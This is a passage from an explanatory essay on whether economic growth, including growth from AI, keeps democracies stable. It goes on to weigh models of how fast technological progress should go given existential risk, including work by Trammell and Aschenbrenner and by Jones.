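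Zero-sum thinking is also very different from political breakdown. Americans in the survey who thought in more zero-sum terms were more likely to favour redistribution, affirmative action and tighter limits on immigration. These are all ordinary positions in a democracy, and Chinoy and colleagues did not study whether the people who hold them see the political system as less legitimate.

*(Successful) Democracies Breed Their Own Support* (Acemoglu, Ajzenman and colleagues, 2023; published in the Review of Economic Studies in 2025) bears more directly on stability. It examines whether people who have lived under a democracy that works become more willing to defend it. It draws on about 560,000 interviews in 110 countries, in which people said, for example, whether they would approve of army rule or of a strong leader who ignores parliament. Countries became or stopped being democracies at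 different times, so the number of years people have lived under democracy varies with their age and country. The researchers compared age groups within each country with one another, with the same age groups abroad, and with themselves in earlier and later surveys.

Acemoglu and colleagues found that ten more years of economically successful democracy raised support for democracy by between 4% and 8% of a standard deviation, a measure of how much people's answers typically vary. Average differences between countries are also small, and 4% is more than half the gap between the United States and Argentina. They found similar results among immigrants, whose experience of democracy depended on their country of origin and their age when they left. Ten more years of unsuccessful democracy had no significant effect.

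This is good evidence for one part of Friedman's thesis, that growth strengthens people's attachment to democracy. It is weaker evidence that slow growth destroys that attachment, because the bad years seem to have left support unchanged rather than reduced it. Controlling corruption, keeping the peace and providing public services also built support, and a government can work on all of these when its economy is growing slowly.

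Acemoglu and colleagues found that democracies with more public support had fewer coups and less political instability after an economic shock, though they call this part of their evidence suggestive. If it is right, a democracy's past success helps it survive a later crash, but it remains unclear whether 3% growth builds more support than 2% growth.

### Olson's case against rapid growth

The American economist Mancur Olson argued in his 1963 article *Rapid Growth as a Destabilizing Force* that fast growth could itself cause unrest. This challenged a common Cold War belief that growth in poor countries would keep communists out of power. In rapid growth, he wrote, new methods replace old ones, new industries grow up in new places, and people leave the villages and extended families that used to support them in hard times. Some of them get rich quickly and want political influence to match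 their money. Others lose a trade or a position they had counted on, and they resent their poverty more than people who have always been poor do.

Olson pointed out that average income can rise even while most people's incomes fall. Suppose that ten households each earn 10, and a new industry then raises the income of two households to 25 and cuts the other eight to 9. Total income has grown by 22 percent, from 100 to 122, but eight of the ten households are poorer.

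Olson did not think that stagnation guaranteed peace, or that rapid decline was any better than rapid growth, since both move people up and down the social order. He expected the most calm where the economy was neither growing nor shrinking rapidly. His theory is therefore compatible with the research on crashes. The eight households in the example have suffered a sudden fall in income, just as African farmers do in a drought, but their loss does not show in the national growth figures.

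Olson's evidence was mostly historical, and examples are easy to find on both sides. Egypt's economy grew by about 5% in 2010, and protesters brought down President Hosni Mubarak in February 2011. China's economy grew much faster than that for three decades while the Communist Party stayed in power. The survey by Chinoy and colleagues is also somewhat at odds with Olson's argument, since he would have expected the families that had fallen in rank to be the bitter ones. His argument shows that high average growth is not enough to infer stability without knowing who is gaining and who is losing, but it does not prove that fast growth usually destabilises a country.

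### Whether Japan is a fair counterexample

Japan's stock and property bubble burst at the start of the 1990s, after decades of rapid growth. Output per person has since grown by a little under 1% a year, and average pay after inflation has hardly grown. More than thirty years of slow growth have not led to political breakdown. Japan has had no coup or civil war, and it has held its elections and obeyed their results. There has been political violence, including a religious sect's nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 and the murder of the former prime minister Shinzo Abe in 2022, but neither attack came close to overthrowing the state.

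Defenders of the growth claim can reply that Japan did grow. At 0.8% a year, output per person rises by about 27% in thirty years, so most people could still end up better off than their parents. Japan's ageing population also makes its economy look weaker than it was. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and two colleagues calculated that, between 1998 and 2019, output per adult of working age rose by 31.9% in Japan and 29.5% in the United States. Japan is therefore a test of Altman's suggestion that very slow growth is enough to turn politics zero-sum, but it doesn't show what happens when growth stops.

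Japanese politics was not calm, either. Funke and colleagues note that the party system had been very stable for decades before the financial crisis of the 1990s, and that six new parties entered parliament in the four elections from 1990 to 2000. One of them, the Democratic Party of Japan, won a landslide in 2009 and removed the Liberal Democratic Party, which had governed almost without a break since 1955. In 2025 Sanseito, a nationalist party with the slogan "Japanese First", won 14 seats in an upper house election. Funke and colleagues would expect such changes after a financial crisis, although some came long after the ten years within which they found that most effects fade. The changes are not instability in the sense used here, because voters made them under the existing rules.

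The more serious objection is that Japan had unusual advantages. It was already rich when growth slowed, it had few ethnic divisions, and its unemployment rate never rose much above 5%. The government also borrowed heavily, mostly from its own citizens, until its debt exceeded 200% of GDP. Borrowing gave the government money to hand out, as growth does in Altman's argument, so Japan may only have postponed some of its conflicts over who pays. Thiel's warning about promises that depend on future growth still applies to Japan.

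Japan's boom years make a useful comparison because the country already had many of these advantages then. In 1960, when the economy was growing by about 10% a year, huge protests against a security treaty with the United States forced the prime minister to resign, and an ultranationalist stabbed the leader of the Socialist Party to death on a public stage. At the end of that decade, student radicals occupied universities across the country. Cold War politics caused much of this unrest, so it doesn't prove Olson right. But Japan had more unrest in the fast-growing 1960s than in the slow-growing 2000s, which is the opposite of what the growth claim predicts.

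Japan is a fair counterexample to the claim that a rich democracy will break down within a generation if it grows slowly. It is much weaker evidence about poor or deeply divided countries, or about an economy with no growth at all. Italy is closer to the no-growth case. Its output per person was about the same in 2019 as in 2000, and its unemployment, unlike Japan's, was high, exceeding 12% in 2014. Its politics became very volatile. The Five Star Movement, a new party opposed to the whole political establishment, won 25.5% of the vote in the 2013 general election and entered government five years later. It did so by winning votes and forming a coalition, and the constitution remained in force.

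## Whether growth from AI would steady or unsettle society

The growth claim is Altman's 2013 argument plus the premise that growth now depends on AI. The addition works only if AI raises output substantially and enough people share in the gain to keep politics calm.

### What AI adds to output now

In May 2026, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been President Trump's top AI adviser until that March, made a bold version of the claim. According to Fortune (2026), he wrote that AI had accounted for 75% of US economic growth in the first quarter, and that "stopping progress in AI would be equivalent to halting the U.S. economy".

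Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, got a much smaller figure in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026). He used a model that Federal Reserve staff use for forecasting to estimate how large the economy would be without the boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment exceeded its old trend by 1.3% of GDP, but it had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the equipment is imported. If a company spends $100 on a data centre and $75 of that goes on imports, which is the share Furman assumes, only $25 pays for American output. Counting the spending without subtracting the imports therefore makes AI's contribution look four times as large as it is, which may be part of how Sacks reached 75%.

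Higher share prices have added about as much to GDP as building data centres has, because shareholders who feel richer spend more. Including this effect, Furman puts the total gain at about 0.6% of GDP, or roughly 0.3 percentage points of growth a year over the two years or so since data-centre spending took off.

If companies had spent less on AI, some of the money and labour would have gone elsewhere, as Yglesias (2026) points out in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*. Brainard (2025), a former vice-chair of the Federal Reserve, argues that the AI sector's demand for capital raises borrowing costs and crowds out investment in other industries. Furman's figures fit that account. Excluding data centres and power, spending on non-residential construction fell 13% in a year after adjusting for costs, and spending on factories fell 22%.

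Construction and share prices can't keep raising output for decades. AI can do that only by making workers more productive. Furman thinks this has begun, but he calls the signs "debatable and not large" and leaves them out of his estimate. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), also found small effects so far. It attributes the recent rise in productivity growth mainly to causes that predate the spread of generative AI, and notes that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

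Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reported a more optimistic reading of the same rise, in which productivity follows a J-curve. Companies that adopt a major technology first spend years retraining staff and reorganising, with little increase in productivity, and the gains come later. If that is right, today's small effects are a poor guide to the next decade, but they do show that American growth doesn't yet depend on AI in the way Sacks described.

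### What growth of 20 to 30% a year would take

Some forecasters expect far more growth. Dorrell's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* describes predictions that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at almost any mental work, will raise growth to between 20% and 30% a year and keep it there. An economy growing 25% a year doubles in about three years, compared with 35 years at 2% growth.

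These forecasts assume that AI will eventually do any task a person can do, from technical research to making a coffee, and do it better and more cheaply. In Solow's model, extra machines add less and less because there are only so many workers to use them. If machines can also do the workers' jobs, that limit disappears and the economy can grow as fast as it can build machines:

growth rate = share of output invested × yearly output per dollar of machines − share of machines that wear out each year

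Suppose that each year a country invests 30% of its output, a dollar of machines produces a dollar's worth of goods, and 10% of the machines wear out. Growth is then 0.3 × 1 − 0.1, or 20%. If a dollar of machines produces only 50 cents' worth, growth drops to 5%. The forecasts therefore depend on machines being cheap relative to what they produce, as well as able to do every job.

AI researchers could keep improving the machines, which would accelerate growth. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) cites a model by three economists in which AI takes over the production of ideas and income per person becomes infinite within a finite time. No real economy can do that, so the result is better read as a prediction that growth would keep accelerating until it met some obstacle the model leaves out.

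One such obstacle is work that machines can't do. Suppose every unit of output takes an hour of work that AI could do and an hour that only a person could do. If AI does its hour for free, the same workforce can make twice as much, but no more. Growth of 20 to 30% for many years would require almost complete automation, which would also put wages in the most danger.

### How output can rise while wages fall

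An employer has no reason to pay a person more than a machine costs for the same work. Suppose an economy produces 100 units. Its 60 workers earn 1 unit each, and the owners of land, buildings and machines get the other 40. Then somebody invents a machine that can do any of the workers' jobs for 0.5 units. Output doubles, but the workers have to accept 0.5 units each or lose their jobs.

| | Workers | Owners | Total |
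|---|---|---|---|
| Before the machines | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| After the machines | 30 | 170 | 200 |
| After a tax of 40 on owners, paid to workers | 70 | 130 | 200 |

In the last row, everyone is better off than at the start, so growth can still benefit everyone. But workers gain only if the government taxes the owners, who will compare their 130 with the 170 they would otherwise have kept. This kind of growth leaves the government with the fight over shares that Altman hoped growth would prevent.

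Dorrell describes a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which wages may rise for ever if automation is slow enough that there is always enough work left for people. In the model, wages collapse if there is a limit to how complex a task people can manage and machines reach it. They can also collapse earlier if automation moves faster than investment and too many displaced workers compete for the remaining work.

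Daniel Susskind doubts that automation will be complete. According to Dorrell, Susskind argues that people may prefer human artists, teachers and psychologists, and may feel obliged to keep humans involved in medicine and politics, though he accepts that these attitudes could change as AI improves. For now, a wage collapse is only a forecast. Carollo and colleagues found that AI's effects on the American labour market were small and mixed.

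If wages collapsed, the government would struggle to pay for the transfer in the table, because so much of its revenue comes from taxing work. By Dorrell's figures, taxes on employment supplied about 67% of government revenue in the United States in 2024 and 46% in the United Kingdom. Mass unemployment would shrink this revenue just as more people needed support. Governments could tax capital more heavily, but its owners can move it abroad. IMF researchers modelled a 15% tax on capital income in the UK and found that many households would gain, but that the total income lost was more than twice what the tax raised.

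### Voters who lose from automation

Europe's experience with industrial robots suggests how people vote when machines threaten their work. Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig studied 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015 in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (2021). A person's current job is a poor measure of exposure to robots, because a welder who lost work to a robot may now be a security guard. The researchers therefore estimated which jobs each person would probably have held in the labour market before robots spread. They combined this estimate with measures of how easily machines could do those jobs and how quickly the country was adopting robots.

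People more exposed to robots were more likely to support radical-right parties. The link remained after the researchers accounted for hostility to immigrants, fear of losing status, traditional values and globalisation. Robots create winners and losers in the same town, so comparisons between regions hid much of the economic distress and political dissatisfaction, and national output figures can do the same.

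The study covers factory robots and voting, and a change in how people vote is much less serious than political breakdown. AI may do more to displace office workers, and nobody knows which parties they would support if they lost their jobs.

Voters have already resisted the data centres built for AI. On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 US states decided 41 local measures on data centres, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry in nearly all of them. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Opponents complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution. Neighbours bear these externalities, while most of the gains go to customers and shareholders elsewhere.

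Opposition was probably already strong in the towns that held votes, and people can oppose a nearby data centre without opposing AI. Voting on data centres is also a normal part of a stable democracy. Still, the results count against the idea that people will welcome growth from AI simply because it is growth.

Workers have resisted as well. Dorrell mentions the Hollywood screenwriters who struck in 2023 and won limits on AI in scriptwriting, and American dockworkers who won protection against fully automated equipment. The economist Tyler Cowen predicts a "massive fight" once AI visibly changes the world people grew up in. If Korinek and Suh are right that wages hold up better when automation is slow, such resistance could protect the workers whose replacement it delays, while reducing growth somewhat.

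### Whether rich countries can absorb the shock

Michael Strain, an economist at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, is more confident. In *How Much AI-Driven Productivity Growth Do We Want?* (Project Syndicate, 2026), he argues that rich countries could cope with productivity growth of 5% or 6% a year and that its benefits would clearly outweigh its drawbacks. Productivity grew by about 3% a year at the peak of the internet boom. Living standards would double in 24 years at that rate and in 12 years at 6%.

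Strain accepts that rapid change can do great harm. During the Industrial Revolution, average wages in Britain stagnated or fell for at least the last two decades of the eighteenth century, and some economists think typical workers waited several more decades to benefit. He argues that the United States handled the computer revolution much better, partly because it had a safety net and wider access to education. He also asks readers to consider later generations. Many people in the declining industrial towns of the American Midwest would have preferred slower change, but people today are glad their ancestors did not hold back electrification.

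This argument is good for AI that resembles earlier technology, where most displaced workers eventually find other jobs. It is much weaker for the near-complete automation behind forecasts of 20 to 30%, which might leave no other jobs to find and less tax revenue to pay for the safety net. Strain also writes of technology that "the faster it improves, the greater the social instability", though he thinks the instability is worth accepting for higher living standards. Someone who wants growth because it keeps society stable can't use that defence.

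Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, describes a much darker tail risk, an unlikely but extreme outcome. In this scenario, governments desperate for growth exempt AI companies from ordinary rules, and a few giants in the United States and China absorb much of the world economy. Because machines can do the work and the fighting, the elite no longer needs the rest of the population and loses its reasons to support public schools or a basic income. Meanwhile, people who can't compete with AI stop learning difficult skills, and human productivity collapses. The closest precedent he can find is what colonialism did to indigenous societies. He thinks output might shrink in such a world rather than grow as promised.

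Each step could fail. Carvalho acknowledges that the concentration of economic power depends on how hard it is for rivals to catch up with the leading models, and he proposes stronger competition policy to prevent it. But the growth claim overlooks a danger he identifies. Throughout history, rulers have had to share some of their wealth because they needed workers and soldiers and feared revolt. If AI removed those constraints, the resulting order might be politically stable in the sense used here, since the people it impoverished could not overturn it.

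Tim Jackson, a post-growth economist who thinks rich countries should stop treating growth as a goal, argued in *Prosperity without Growth* (2009) that rising productivity makes an economy dependent on growth. If each hour of work produces 5% more every year, a country has to sell 5% more every year to keep everyone employed for the same hours. By this reasoning, AI would increase the growth that society needs as well as the growth it gets. The alternative is to shorten everyone's hours, for example by cutting a 40-hour week to about 38 hours in the first year. That only helps if hourly pay rises along with productivity, so the problem of who gets the gains remains.

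### Whether markets depend on AI

Another version of the growth claim concerns financial stability. If share prices depend on AI spending, a slowdown in that spending could do harm, regardless of how much AI later raises productivity.

On 14 September 2026, two days after the executives called for a slowdown, Nvidia's shares fell by 3.36%, cutting its market value by $176.6 billion, according to *“AI减速论”砸向芯片股，英伟达市值一夜蒸发超1700亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese business outlet Yicai (第一财经). Micron, which makes memory chips, fell by 5.25%, and ASML, a Dutch company that makes chipmaking machines, fell by 7.25%. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell by only 0.48%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026). Oil prices and bond yields also rose that day, and traders expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates, so the executives' words don't account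 for the whole fall.

The drop did not last either. Two bulletins from the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻, *费城半导体指数跌6%，报11114.65点* (2026) and *费城半导体指数日内跌2%* (2026), imply that the main index of chipmakers' shares was about 5% higher on 23 September than before the drop.

Shares in some of the companies that buy the chips rose. *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) reports an explanation from Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson. If AI progress slowed, Microsoft, Amazon and Google could stop building data centres and collect the returns on those they already had. Their spending would fall while their revenue kept rising. Luria also doubted that a slowdown was happening, because no company had announced a halt to training. The day's prices therefore reflect a guess about a possible slowdown and can't show what a real one would do.

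A much larger fall followed, this time because investors worried about whether AI spending would pay off. The S&P 500 lost about $8 trillion in the six weeks after its record on 6 October, according to *'Doesn't answer the big questions'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). It regained about $3 trillion on 23 November, when Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive 11 days after he resigned. Trump said he had "convinced" the board to take Huang back. A stock market that can move this much when one executive returns is a poor basis for social stability.

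The effect on the economy would probably be smaller than those sums suggest. Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026) uses an estimate that Americans spend about 2.7 cents less for every dollar they lose in share wealth. At that rate, a lasting loss of $8 trillion would cut spending by about $216 billion, or about 0.6% of GDP. In Furman's model, an end to the data-centre boom and the loss of the AI share gains would reduce growth by about half a percentage point in the next year and a quarter of a point in the year after, well short of a recession. These calculations assume an orderly decline. Econbrowser warns that a disorderly one would create uncertainty and depress spending further. Political Wire's *What an AI Bust Could Mean for the Economy* (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that many people believe a large cut in AI investment "could cripple economic growth".

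How much an AI bust would unsettle society depends largely on how companies have paid for the boom. A fall in share prices makes shareholders poorer, but borrowers who fail can also bring down their lenders. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that five large technology companies will together invest more than $800 billion in 2026, up from about $97 billion in 2020, and that this investment will for the first time exceed what their operations bring in. Companies are covering the gap with leases, joint ventures and private loans, some of which make it harder to see who owes what. Funke and colleagues found that downturns with a banking crisis raised the far-right vote most, so growing debt makes an AI bust more politically dangerous than a fall in share prices alone.

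While still at the White House, Sacks said that a reversal of AI investment would risk a recession and that "we can't afford to go backwards", according to Asianet Newsable, though he opposed bailing out AI companies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has dismissed the idea that the AI boom poses a systemic risk, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *US Treasury Secretary Bessent dismisses AI bubble fears*. If Bessent is right that even a bust would not endanger the whole system, a gradual slowdown shouldn't either.

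The argument from dependence gives governments a reason to avoid a sudden stop. Whether it also gives them a reason to continue at full speed depends on whether the spending will pay off. Companies that slow down now can expect to earn most of the returns later if it does, but continuing makes the eventual losses larger if it doesn't. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can AI Productivity Grow Fast Enough to Justify Big Tech’s Spending?* (2026) suggests that productivity may need to nearly triple to justify the investment. Van Nieuwerburgh projects $10.3 trillion of spending between 2025 and 2032, or about $1.3 trillion a year. Each year of that spending would leave more debt if the boom then failed.

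## Whether faster innovation makes humanity's survival more or less likely

Some defenders of innovation argue that stopping it would not make humanity safe in the long run. Humanity already has technologies that could destroy it, they say, and a society that stopped inventing would live with those dangers for longer. If they are right, people who slow technology down to protect humanity may be endangering it.

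### State risk and transition risk

A hazard rate is the chance of catastrophe in a given period, given that none has happened before. At a constant rate of 0.2% a year, the chance of surviving a century is 0.998 to the power of 100, or 81.9%, which leaves an 18.1% chance of catastrophe. Over 1,000 years, the chance of catastrophe rises to 86%. No civilisation can last for ever at a constant hazard rate above zero, so long-term survival requires a rate that keeps falling.

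The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished two kinds of existential risk, state risk and transition risk, and McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, applied the distinction to AI. State risk accumulates for as long as a society stays in its present condition. For example, each year that several countries keep nuclear missiles ready to launch brings another chance of nuclear war. Transition risk arises once, when a society goes through a particular change. McAleese classifies the creation of superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, as a transition risk. The danger would jump when somebody built it and then stop rising, either because the catastrophe had happened or because a well-aligned system could remove the other risks.

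State risk grows the longer humanity stays in a dangerous situation, which is a reason to get out of it quickly. Transition risk comes from the change itself, so it is a reason to prepare carefully first.

William MacAskill, another philosopher, argues against standing still in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He thinks growth could stop for centuries, because each new discovery takes more researchers than the last and falling birth rates will eventually limit the number of researchers. The danger would depend on the technology people had when progress stopped. If it had stopped in the 1920s, people would have kept burning coal and oil, with no clean alternative, until they had badly damaged the climate or run out of fuel. A future society might get stuck when engineered viruses are easy to make but nobody has invented a good defence. MacAskill compares humanity to a climber on a cliff without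 ropes, who will tire and fall if they stay put and will be safe only at the top.

This is a good argument against stopping innovation for centuries. It is much less useful for deciding how fast to innovate, since a society can pause to test a new technology before going further. It also assumes that some level of technology is safe enough to last.

### A century of waiting or twenty fast years

Suppose humanity can take a slow path or a fast one. On the slow path, the hazard rate for catastrophe is 0.2% a year for a century. On the fast path, it is 0.4% a year, but new inventions end the danger after 20 years. The table compares the chances of catastrophe on the two paths, with some variations.

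| Path | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Slow: a century at 0.2% a year | 18.1% |
| Fast: 20 years at 0.4% a year, then safety | 7.7% |
| Fast, with a one-off transition risk of 15% | 21.5% |
| Slow, followed by the same 15% transition risk | 30.4% |
| Slow, followed by a 5% transition risk | 22.2% |

If there is only state risk, the fast path is much safer, with a 92.3% chance of survival compared with 81.9% on the slow path, even though each year on the fast path is twice as dangerous. A transition risk of 15% reverses the result by lowering the fast path's chance of survival to 78.5% (85% of 92.3%). The two paths are equally safe when the transition risk is about 11.3%, since 88.7% of 92.3% is 81.9%.

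That comparison assumes that the slow path avoids the transition altogether. If people on the slow path only postpone it, they face the century's state risk and then the transition risk as well. Waiting a century then lowers their total risk only if they use the time to cut the transition risk from 15% to about 4%. Ending the comparison after a century also favours the slow path, because its risk of 0.2% a year continues beyond that point. After about 121 years, its total risk exceeds the fast path's 21.5%, which includes the transition.

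McAleese applied similar reasoning to the date of superintelligence. He guessed that building it in 2022 would have carried a 50% risk of existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would lower that risk by about one percentage point. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates that natural disasters such as asteroid strikes add only about 0.0001 percentage points of existential risk a year, so they give almost no reason to hurry, though man-made dangers give a stronger one. Under McAleese's rule, delay makes sense as long as it lowers the risk from AI faster than the other risks build up. He says his figures for AI are guesses, but the rule doesn't depend on them.

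### Less time at each dangerous level

In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), Philip Trammell, an economist at Stanford, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, model the case against stagnation mathematically. They conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is usually above zero and "may easily be high". Aschenbrenner had earlier argued in Works in Progress' *The Risks of Stagnation* that humanity may be advanced enough to destroy itself but not rich enough to care sufficiently about safety, and that if it stopped there it would "simply stagnate at this high level of risk".

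In an earlier version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) begin with a world where nobody makes safety policy and the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology. Each level adds to the total risk according to how dangerous it is and how long people stay there:

total risk = sum over all levels of (hazard rate at that level × years spent there)

chance of survival = e^(−total risk)

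Suppose that technology passes through three levels with hazard rates of 0.1%, 0.4% and 0.1% a year, and then becomes perfectly safe. If humanity spends 50 years at each level, the total hazard is 0.05 + 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.30, and it has a 74% chance of surviving. If it moves through the levels twice as fast, the total hazard is 0.15 and the chance rises to 86%. Faster progress makes survival more likely in this model, although people alive at the time might think the opposite because the most dangerous period begins after 25 years instead of 50.

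The other possibility is that technology never becomes safe enough. The total risk is then infinite and catastrophe is eventually certain, so a temporary acceleration cannot make it more likely. A permanent acceleration might even make survival possible, by getting people through the later levels of technology quickly enough to keep the total risk finite. Permanent stagnation is always fatal eventually because the hazard rate stays above zero. Going back to a safer time wouldn't help for long either. If a disaster returned the world to its condition in 1924, people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and dirty industrialisation of the past century again.

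One weakness of this model is that it gives no reason to expect technology to become safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that without such a reason, anyone who speeds up progress is acting on "blind hope". They also cite the philosopher David Thorstad's complaint that people have mostly asserted that the present danger is temporary without defending the claim well.

Another weakness is that the model uses an infinite time horizon. At a hazard rate of 0.001% a year, stagnation would end in catastrophe after 100,000 years on average. A commenter in the online discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* pointed out that if risk is low today and the peak ahead is very high, stagnation might be better. That conclusion doesn't hold in the model over an infinite horizon, but someone who cares mainly about the next thousand years could reasonably reach it.

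### Why richer people might buy more safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's answer to the charge of blind hope is that growth changes what people want. In their fuller model, better technology raises the amount people could consume, and they decide how much of it to give up for safety. They might spend money on detecting pandemics, for example, or ban a profitable but risky production process. The hazard rate depends on both technology and that decision:

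hazard rate = constant × (technology)^α × (share of potential output consumed)^β

In their main example, α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and people consume everything they can, the hazard rate doubles. If they instead keep their consumption unchanged, the share they consume falls to a half and the hazard rate is multiplied by 2 × ¼, or halved. The same invention can therefore raise or lower the risk, depending on how much of the gains people consume.

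A planner decides for everyone how much to spend on safety. At first people are poor and badly need more consumption, so the planner spends nothing on safety and the hazard rate rises with technology. Later, extra consumption matters less to them and they have a better future to lose, so the planner diverts a growing share of output to safety and the hazard rate falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a curve economists have drawn for pollution, which often rises as a country industrialises and falls once it is rich. Acceleration helps more here than in the model without policy. People leave each dangerous level of technology sooner, and the planner also spends more on safety in advance because the future is worth more.

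In their simulation, the risk of a man-made existential catastrophe is about 0.1% a year today, peaks a little below 0.2% around the middle of this century and then declines. Even with ideal policy, humanity has only about a 65% chance of avoiding such a catastrophe from now on. Leaping ten years ahead in technology raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points, and the gain would disappear if the leap itself carried a one-off risk of just over 1%.

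In the simulation, the planner also spends nothing on safety until the hazard rate peaks. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this potentially unappealing and say that small changes to the formula would remove it. After the peak, with their figures, technology keeps growing by 2% a year, but consumption grows by only 0.8% in the long run because safety absorbs the rest. The model's case for faster growth therefore depends on people eventually giving up more than half of the growth in their consumption.

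Whether they would do so depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. If γ is above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and wellbeing approaches a ceiling. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that humanity can survive indefinitely in their model only if γ is above 1. Otherwise people always value extra consumption too much to reduce the hazard rate fast enough. If γ is below 1, acceleration can shorten the expected life of civilisation, because people move from a fairly safe level of technology to a permanently more dangerous one. Their simulation sets γ at 1.5, a central estimate from research on how people save and spend.

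### When acceleration raises the total risk

The argument so far assumes that everything affecting risk speeds up equally, including vaccines, treaties and safety research. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which protective tools and institutions instead improve on their own schedule, dividing the hazard rate by a factor proportional to the square of elapsed time. If dangerous technology grows more slowly than linearly with time, the total risk is finite and humanity may survive. If somebody speeds it up so that it grows faster than linearly, the total risk becomes infinite and catastrophe is certain.

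This case is closer than a general acceleration to the worry about AI companies' shrinking safety margins. The model therefore supports those companies only if AI speeds up safety work as much as it speeds up the danger.

Acceleration can also raise the total danger when the danger comes from making new discoveries rather than from living with old ones. Doubling the speed halves the time it takes to make a given set of discoveries. If it also doubles the yearly danger, the total stays the same, as it would if each experiment carried a fixed chance of disaster. If it quadruples the yearly danger, the total doubles. That could happen if researchers ran experiments too quickly to learn from each before starting the next.

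Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept this in the December 2025 version. A passage quoted in the business newsletter 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) says that faster growth increases transition risk if the danger rises more than proportionally with the speed of experimentation. The safest growth rate may then be limited, and although it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk, it can still be lower than the present rate. 2PM nonetheless says that risk "is outrun", and Faster, Please!'s *AI acceleration*, which drew on the 2024 version, concludes that slowing AI "may be the biggest risk of all". Neither conclusion follows from a model of technology as a whole. To apply the model to AI, 2PM and Faster, Please! would have to show that AI removes more state risk than its arrival adds in transition risk.

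Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who helped develop the method of training models on human feedback, took a more neutral view of speed in his 2014 essay *On Progress and Prosperity*. He argues that growth must eventually stop because resources and possible inventions will run out. Faster progress means reaching that final plateau sooner, but doesn't make it higher. This benefits people alive today a lot, but makes little difference to a future that could last for millions of years. Faster progress also brings forward the dangers that technology creates. It doesn't change the timing of dangers such as asteroids, but those are small. Christiano thinks the kinds of progress people make matter more for the far future than the overall speed of progress.

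Christiano's conclusion matches Trammell and Aschenbrenner's case in which each experiment carries a fixed risk. Christiano differs from Trammell and Aschenbrenner on the size of the dangers that accumulate with time. If existing nuclear arsenals and biotechnology carry a risk of 0.1% a year, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, delay adds significant danger even if asteroids hardly matter. If most of the danger comes from technologies that nobody has built yet, Christiano is closer to the truth, and it makes sense to develop protective technologies before dangerous ones.

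### How much extinction risk growth is worth

Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask which speed is safest. The Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much danger people should accept in exchange for becoming richer. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a constant yearly risk of killing everyone. People can run it for as long as they like and then switch it off. He shows that they should keep it running while

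growth rate from AI ÷ yearly risk of extinction > value of a year of life

where the value of a year of life is a multiple of what a person consumes in a year. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000, so the multiple is about 6. If the AI carries a yearly risk of 1%, the left-hand side is 10 and they should switch it on. At 2% it is 5, and they should never start. Jones says that he "completely made up" these two risks to illustrate the trade-off, but they show how much can depend on a single percentage point.

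As people get richer, the value they place on a year of life rises as a multiple of their consumption. They should switch the AI off when that multiple reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on γ. The following results assume a yearly risk of 1%.

| γ | Years of running the AI | Consumption grows to | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times its old level | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
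| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

With γ at 1, people gain so much from each doubling of consumption that they accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ at 2, they gain little from later doublings and have much more reason to protect what they have. This is why economists say the curvature of utility decides the answer. A graph of wellbeing against consumption bends more sharply when γ is higher.

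Jones then treats the danger as a single transition risk. People decide once whether to adopt an AI that raises growth permanently from 2% to 10% a year, knowing that it may kill everyone immediately. The highest risk they should accept is

cut-off = 1 − (welfare without AI ÷ welfare if AI succeeds)

He also calculates the cut-off for a "singularity", in which AI immediately makes consumption infinite, and for an AI that halves the death rate, raising the average lifespan from 100 years to 200.

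| γ | 10% growth | Singularity | 10% growth and longer lives | Singularity and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

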